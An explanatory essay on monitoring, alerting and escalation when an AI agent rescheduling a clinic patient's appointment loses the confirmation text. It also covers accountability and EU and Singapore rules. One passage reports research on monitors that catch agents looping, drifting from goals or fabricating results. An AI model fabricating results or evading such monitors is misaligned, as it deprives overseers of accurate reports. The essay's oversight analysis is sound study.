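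Alarms for people involve a similar choice. Suppose the clinic sends a test every five minutes and 1% of tests fail for harmless reasons. An alarm after every failed test would go off about three times a day, and staff would soon ignore it. If the alarm requires two failures in a row, a false alarm occurs about every 35 days, and the clinic still learns of a complete outage within about ten minutes. But a fault that loses 5% of texts at random would take about 35 hours on average to set off this alarm. The clinic could use the two-failure rule for urgent alarms and review the overall failure rate each day to find smaller losses.

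Automatic repairs can do more damage than the original fault. In an Azure incident that Huang and colleagues describe, a storage server was running out of capacity, but a bug hid this from the program that assigned it work. The program kept sending data, so the server crashed, restarted and crashed again. A monitor eventually took it out of service, which put more load on the remaining servers. Some of those failed in the same way, and the failure spread.

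A thorough health check can also turn a short delay into a full outage. Suppose a booking system runs on four computers, and each one's health check includes the database they share. If the database is slow for a few seconds, all four fail the check at once, and software that removes unhealthy computers would take the whole system offline. It is safer to base restarts and removals on the simple first-level check and to use the deeper checks for alerts.

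The checks also use capacity. Huang and colleagues warn that too much test traffic can add load to a system that is already struggling. If 2,000 agents each check the booking system every five seconds, it has to answer 400 extra requests a second. One shared monitor could run the check every 30 seconds and let all the agents read its latest result.

Test texts cost money as well. Sending one every five minutes would mean 288 tests a day, nearly three times the clinic's 100 real texts. Sending one every 15 minutes during a ten-hour working day would mean about 40, and the receipts for patients' texts would provide the rest of the evidence.

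## Escalation, correction and responsibility

At 14:00 on Thursday, the reconciliation program marks the text to patient 2087 as uncertain. Repeating the request with the same key would only return the provider's saved reply, and a successful test text wouldn't show what happened to the original, so a person has to take over. Escalation means handing an unresolved failure to a named person with a deadline.

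### The clinic's escalation rule

The clinic should write its rule before anything fails. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, report on three workshops that NIST, the US standards agency, held in 2025 with people who build, use or study AI systems. One participant said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly. The clinic's rule could look like this:

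| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| What triggers an alert? | The provider reports a failure, an expected event is unconfirmed at its deadline, retries have run out, or the daily comparison finds a message nobody approved |
| Who receives it? | The coordinator |
| What does she see? | What she approved, what the software has confirmed, what is still unknown, and what to do by when |
| How long does she have? | One working hour to accept the alert, and until Friday 13:00 to start phoning |
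| Who is next? | The receptionist on duty, then the practice manager |

A single timeout shouldn't trigger an alert while the software can still retry safely. If 20 texts on one phone network have no receipts, the clinic needs to have someone phone the patients and also alert whoever deals with the provider, so that the route can be repaired.

The alert can be short: "Patient 2087's appointment is now Monday 15:00, confirmed in the diary. The text telling the patient has no delivery receipt after four hours, so they may not know. Please start phoning by Friday 13:00." If the alert just said "text failed", the coordinator might reasonably send a second text.

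AWS warns that an approval request with no time limit can stall indefinitely when the reviewer is away. It recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or a manager, or falling back to a safe default, which is typically to block the action. Blocking makes sense for an action that hasn't happened yet, but the clinic has already moved the appointment, and doing nothing would harm the patient. The clinic's fallback therefore has to be an action, such as asking another doctor to see the patient if they turn up on Tuesday.

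### Working back from the harm

The deadline should depend on how long the clinic can still prevent the harm. Let *L* be the last moment when telling the patient is useful, *F* the time it takes to reach them, *n* the number of people in the chain, and *A* the time each person has to accept the alert. If nobody before the last person responds, the latest safe time for the first alert is

*L* − *F* − *n* × *A*

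The coordinator could phone as late as Monday at 15:00, but the patient couldn't get there in time. Suppose the clinic wants the patient to know before it closes for the weekend, so *L* is Friday 17:00. The clinic allows four hours for repeated calls because some patients don't pick up the first time. If three people handle the alert in turn, with an hour each, it must go out by 10:00 on Friday.

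If the clinic is open from 9:00 to 17:00, the reconciliation program raises its alert at 14:00 on Thursday. If the coordinator doesn't accept it by 15:00, it goes to the receptionist, and at 16:00 to the manager. If all three miss it, a second round can run from 9:00 to 12:00 on Friday, ending an hour before the calls have to start. An alert raised four working hours later, at 10:00 on Friday, would leave time for only one round.

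The same formula shows when waiting for a receipt is a mistake. Suppose that at 15:00 on Thursday the coordinator moves an appointment to 9:00 on Friday. *L* is now Thursday 17:00, so the latest safe alert would have been at 10:00 on Thursday, five hours before the approval. The clinic should phone that patient straight away and treat the text as a reminder.

Accepting an alert should stop it from going to the next person, but the failure should stay open until somebody records that the patient knows about Monday. Otherwise the coordinator could accept the alert, get called away, and leave everyone else thinking she had dealt with it.

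### Lost alerts

An alert is a notification, so it can get lost in the same ways as the text it reports. AgentStatus' *Your Alert Webhooks Are Failing Silently (And You Have No Idea)*, a blog post from a monitoring company, describes three cases. In the first, an administrator replaced the web address that a team used for its Slack alerts, and the old address rejected every alert for 23 days. In the second, Microsoft Teams stopped displaying a team's alerts but still returned a success status. In the third, an alert appeared at 4:17am, but six others had pushed it off the screen by morning, and the problem it reported continued for two more days. The company doesn't name the teams and has a product to sell, but the faults are believable. A delivery status wouldn't have revealed the last two.

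The person who receives an alert should therefore have to press a button to accept it, and the software should repeat the alert until someone does. The clinic also needs a second channel, because the provider that lost the patient's text could easily lose an alert sent by text too. The software could show the alert on the reception computer, then make an automated phone call if nobody accepts it. Neither would depend on the company that handles the texts.

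A second alert channel can hide a fault in the first if nobody checks them separately. One startup in the blog post sent each alert to Slack, email and PagerDuty, a service that wakes on-call staff. PagerDuty rejected every alert for three months. The alerts still reached Slack and email, but staff ignored those at night, and the startup missed two incidents. AgentStatus recommends recording each channel's deliveries separately and sending a weekly test alert that a person must acknowledge on every channel.

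### 386 alerts from 200 failures

Suppose 200 of the clinic's 10,000 notices don't arrive. Its checks detect 95% of those and falsely flag 2% of the notices that do arrive.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not delivered | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Delivered | 196 | 9,604 | 9,800 |
| Total | 386 | 9,614 | 10,000 |

Staff get 190 true alerts and 196 false ones, so slightly more than half of their calls go to patients who already know. This happens despite a low false alarm rate because 49 times as many notices can trigger a false alert as can trigger a true one.

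At 100 notices a day, this means about four alerts a day, or 20 minutes of work if each takes five minutes. A hospital group that sends 10,000 notices a day would need about 32 hours of work a day, which is full-time work for four people. After a few weeks of false alerts, they might start to assume the next one is false too.

Raising the detection rate to 99% would barely change the balance, giving staff 198 true alerts and the same 196 false ones. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% would leave only 49 false alerts, and about 80% of all alerts would be true. Better delivery would make a larger share of alerts false. If only 20 notices in 10,000 got lost, the original checks would produce 19 true alerts and about 200 false ones, so fewer than one alert in ten would be true. A clinic that improves its texting should therefore review its alerts at the same time.

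The 95% and 2% figures are invented, and real monitors may do worse. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested monitors that need very little compute and look for unusual patterns in an agent's steps. They detected 71% of failures at a 5% false alarm rate. At those rates, the clinic would get 142 true alerts and 490 false ones. The comparison is rough, because the monitors looked for agents that loop, drift from their goal or fabricate results, and the tests used fairly small or older models. Looking for a missing delivery receipt is simpler, although networks that don't return receipts make it harder.

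### Which alerts come first

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from the non-profit Partnership on AI, proposes three factors for deciding where monitoring matters most: the stakes of an action, how easily someone can reverse it, and the agent's "affordances", meaning what its design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions. The report also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that badly adjusted monitoring may overwhelm staff or miss critical failures.

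The clinic's text message shows how hard it is to rank actions by type. In the report's examples, scheduling is low-stakes, tasks that affect someone's health are high-stakes, and sending communications is irreversible. Moving a patient's appointment and texting them about it falls into all three categories. The clinic has to consider what would happen to this patient if the text didn't arrive, because a missed follow-up for someone at risk of suicide could do far more harm than a missed blood-pressure check.

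Irreversibility is a good reason to ask for approval before an action, but after a failure it is more useful to ask whether someone can still prevent further harm. A duplicate text is irreversible, but there is no further harm to prevent, so the system doesn't need to interrupt anyone about it.

| Failure | Harm if nobody acts | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No receipt for a text about a follow-up for a patient at risk of suicide | Possibly severe | Interrupt someone now and phone the patient |
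| No receipt for patient 2087's text | A wasted trip and a late appointment | Alert the coordinator, with an hour to accept |
| A patient's card charged twice | Money missing until the refund | Put on today's list |
| The same reminder sent twice | Slight annoyance | Count it in the weekly review |

The agent's affordances don't help much in ranking these alerts, since the lost text matters just as much if a simple script sent it. They are more useful for deciding how widely to look for failures nobody expected. Srikumar, in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, argues that limits on an agent work only for failures people can predict, and that monitoring is for the rest. (Srikumar is also the first author of the Partnership on AI report.)

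### How developers oversee agents

The coordinator may not reliably watch the agent work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes interviews with 17 developers who regularly use coding agents. They rarely watched their agents work, and most never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative. They noticed problems from indirect signs, such as an agent taking unusually long. One said that giving a straying agent more context didn't get it back on track, so it was easier to start again.

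The developers put more effort into the work before and after the agent ran. They set limits, agreed on a plan with the agent, split the task into small pieces, and reviewed the result. But they found the review tiring, partly because they hadn't written the code and partly because every correction meant checking everything again. Many took shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent had followed its plan, treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimming the agent's summary, or trusting the agent in areas they didn't know well.

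Each of these shortcuts has an equivalent at the clinic. A coordinator could assume that the agent did what she approved, or accept "patient notified" as proof that the patient was told. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read, which seems fair. That volume is a good reason to send people a specific discrepancy with a deadline instead of a log to inspect.

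The study is small, and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may be why they didn't watch the agents work. Still, these were experienced users at well-resourced companies, and there is little reason to expect a busy receptionist to supervise an agent more closely.

### Undoing, compensating and informing

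Once someone takes charge of a failure, they can undo the change, take a new action to compensate for it, or only inform the people affected.

Undoing an action means restoring the earlier state. If the coordinator notices within a minute that the tool moved the wrong patient, she can move that patient back, but an hour later someone else may have taken the old slot.

Compensation is a new action that offsets the effect without erasing it. A refund is a familiar example, because both the charge and the refund stay on the statement. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, made this into a method for databases. They split a long job into steps *T*₁, *T*₂, … *T*ₙ, each of which becomes permanent on its own, and write a compensating step *C* for each. If the job fails after step *j*, the software runs

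*T*₁, *T*₂, … *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, … *C*₂, *C*₁

so the compensations run in reverse order. They don't necessarily restore the exact starting state. Cancelling an airline reservation, for example, frees the seat, but it shouldn't reset the number of free seats to the old figure, because other people may have booked in the meantime.

At the clinic, *T*₁ could move the appointment, *T*₂ could move the interpreter, and *T*₃ could send the text. If the interpreter can't come on Monday, the software can move the appointment back to Tuesday, provided someone is available to see the patient then. Sending the text last makes sense because the earlier steps are easier to compensate for.

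The method depends on knowing which steps have taken effect. If the software treats the missing receipt as a failure of *T*₃ and moves everything back to Tuesday, a patient who did receive the text will come on Monday for an appointment that no longer exists. When the outcome is uncertain, it is usually safer to keep the Monday appointment and phone the patient, because a call is useful whether or not the text arrived.

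Some effects can't be undone. If the text went to a number that now belongs to a stranger, the clinic can still tell the patient what happened, correct the phone number, and check whether data protection law requires a report.

A compensating action can also fail silently. The clinic should give it its own key, postcondition and deadline, and link it to the original approval so that anyone reading the record can see both.

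### When a correction needs fresh approval

A safe, unchanged retry stays within the original approval, but most corrections are different actions that the coordinator hasn't approved yet.

| What went wrong | Correction | Fresh approval for the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| The text has no receipt | The receptionist phones the patient | No, because the agent does nothing |
| The text gave the wrong hour | The agent sends a corrected text | Yes, because the wording is new |
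| The interpreter's booking stayed on Tuesday | The agent moves it to Monday | No, if the coordinator had approved exactly that; otherwise yes |
| The booking system also sent a cancellation message | The agent sends an explanation | Yes |
| The Monday slot turns out to be taken | The agent proposes Wednesday | Yes |

Asking for approval every time can delay a correction until it no longer helps, so the clinic may want to approve some corrections in advance. AWS calls a standing approval a persistent trust grant, and recommends limiting each grant to a specific command, form of input or resource, recording it, and making it possible to withdraw. Higher-risk actions should be ineligible or need regular reconfirmation. The clinic could allow its agent to send one fixed sentence, "Please ring reception about your appointment", to a confirmed number when a text has no receipt. That message is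 harmless if the patient already knows. A grant to "fix failed notifications" would be too broad, because it would let the agent rebook people or contact relatives.

### Who answers for the missed appointment

If nobody phones and the patient misses the appointment, responsibility could lie with the coordinator who approved the move, the clinic that chose to use an agent, the software company that built it, or the message provider that accepted the text. Rao and colleagues list "Who is responsible for remediating incidents?" among the questions workshop participants still considered open.

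There are good reasons to hold the coordinator responsible. She is the only one of the four who knows the patient's circumstances, and she could have refused. If approvers face no consequences, approval can become a formality. Naming a responsible person also makes it harder for everyone to blame somebody else. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) similarly says in its summary of Singapore's framework for agents that involving many parties can diffuse accountability.

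The main argument against blaming her is that she had no way to see the failure when she approved the move, so more care wouldn't have changed the result. She probably didn't choose the provider or configure the agent either. One developer in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues had to ask another team to install the agent and didn't think his own team could choose the model. Blaming her could also lead her to refuse sound proposals to protect herself, and it would give the people who could collect delivery receipts no new reason to do so.

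The case is even weaker when one person oversees many decisions. An opinion piece on Singapore Law Watch compares an employee who oversees 10 AI decisions a day with one who oversees 10,000, and argues that a person who can't realistically check or intervene is in the loop "only on paper". The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) also finds many common assumptions about human overseers too optimistic, and warns that systems built on them can harm people. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that agents require more than a human in the loop, and make separate recommendations to the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them.

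The arguments for holding her responsible mostly support something narrower, that she should answer for her decision, given what the screen showed her. The effects are better assigned according to who could have prevented them:

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Her decision, and any alert she accepts | Approving carelessly, or accepting an alert and not acting on it |
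| Clinic | The choice of agent and provider, the checks, and the staffing | The outcome for the patient |
| Agent's developer | What the tool reports and records | A tool that returns "patient notified" when it knows only that the provider accepted the text |
| Message provider | Its own delivery route and status reports | Losses that break its contract, and false status reports |

The clinic should answer to the patient first, because it chose to give this work to an agent and only it could have arranged for someone to phone. It may then have a claim against the provider, but the patient shouldn't have to work out which company lost the text. This is a judgement about who should answer to the patient, not about who must pay compensation, which depends on each country's law of negligence, contracts and defective products.

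Once the coordinator has received an alert with the evidence, the patient's number and enough time to act, she can see the failure and prevent the harm. If she accepts the alert and does nothing, it is reasonable to hold her responsible. If the clinic sent the alert to a screen she can't see on her day off, the clinic is still responsible for the failure.

Two cases outside AI show why the first explanation for a failure deserves some suspicion. VA's deputy secretary blamed the lost orders mainly on human error, but the software had made the mistake easy to make. The Optus engineer who approved a flawed plan can be held responsible for that decision, but not for the alerts and customers' calls that nobody acted on afterwards.

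A contract can settle some of this in advance. Mayer Brown reports that Singapore's framework recommends that organisations divide responsibilities among their own teams and use contracts with outside companies to cover security, performance and data protection. The clinic's performance terms could require the provider to return delivery receipts where the network supplies them, state how long it keeps idempotency keys, and report outages promptly.

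### What the law requires after approval

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and its main duties after approval apply to high-risk systems. In the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. The table calls this company the developer to avoid confusion with the message provider. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system.

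| Subject | Duty for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | The system must be able to record events automatically. Developers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | The developer must design the system so that people can detect anomalies, override its output and stop it. The deployer must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority. |
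| Monitoring (Articles 26 and 72) | The deployer must monitor the system according to the developer's instructions. If it finds a serious risk, it must inform the developer and the authorities and suspend use. The developer must collect and analyse data on how the system performs. |
| Serious incidents (Articles 26 and 73) | The deployer must inform the developer immediately. The developer must report to the authorities within 15 days at most, or 10 days after a death and 2 days after serious disruption of critical infrastructure. |

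These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). It moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

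The clinic's agent would probably not be high-risk even then. The Act's list includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare. An agent that moves a booking and sends a text does neither. A similar agent that decided which patients to see first in an emergency department would probably be high-risk.

Even for a high-risk system, the duties concern how the system operates and don't require a delivery receipt for each message. A clinic could keep every log for six months without learning that a text was lost. The rule on serious incidents does cover deaths and serious harm to health that the system causes indirectly, but it applies after the harm, and a missed routine appointment wouldn't normally count.

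Other laws can apply to the effect itself, whatever caused it. If the clinic's text reaches a stranger, this may be a personal data breach under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The clinic must then notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. This duty has no exception for low-risk software, and it would also apply if a receptionist had typed the wrong number.

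### Official guidance in the United States and Singapore

The NIST report by Rao and colleagues, published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, draws on the workshops and 87 papers to describe what makes monitoring difficult, but it sets no requirements. It sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. It covers only the AI system and the components that interact with it directly. A message provider might count as one of those components, but a patient's phone wouldn't.

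The report describes some of the same obstacles. Participants complained about logs spread across separate systems and about having little insight into outside companies' applications. One asked whether there was a way to "backtrack" after a harm. The workshops produced no agreed answer, so an organisation that wants to trace individual actions can't simply adopt a NIST method.

Singapore's guidance deals more directly with agents. The country's digital ministry, MDDI, announced the framework in January in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the regulator updated it on 20 May with case studies and new practices for third-party agents, multi-agent systems and automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily). The framework recommends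 approval checkpoints, regular audits and real-time monitoring.

The framework is voluntary. When a parliamentary question asked, among other things, about mandatory rules for high-risk sectors, MDDI replied that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, and that it would adjust the framework as necessary. If sending a message counts as irreversible, as it does in the Partnership on AI report, a strict reading of this advice would require a person to review every text. The clinic's coordinator did review her text, so a clinic could follow the advice exactly and still need its own rule for who phones the patient on Thursday afternoon.
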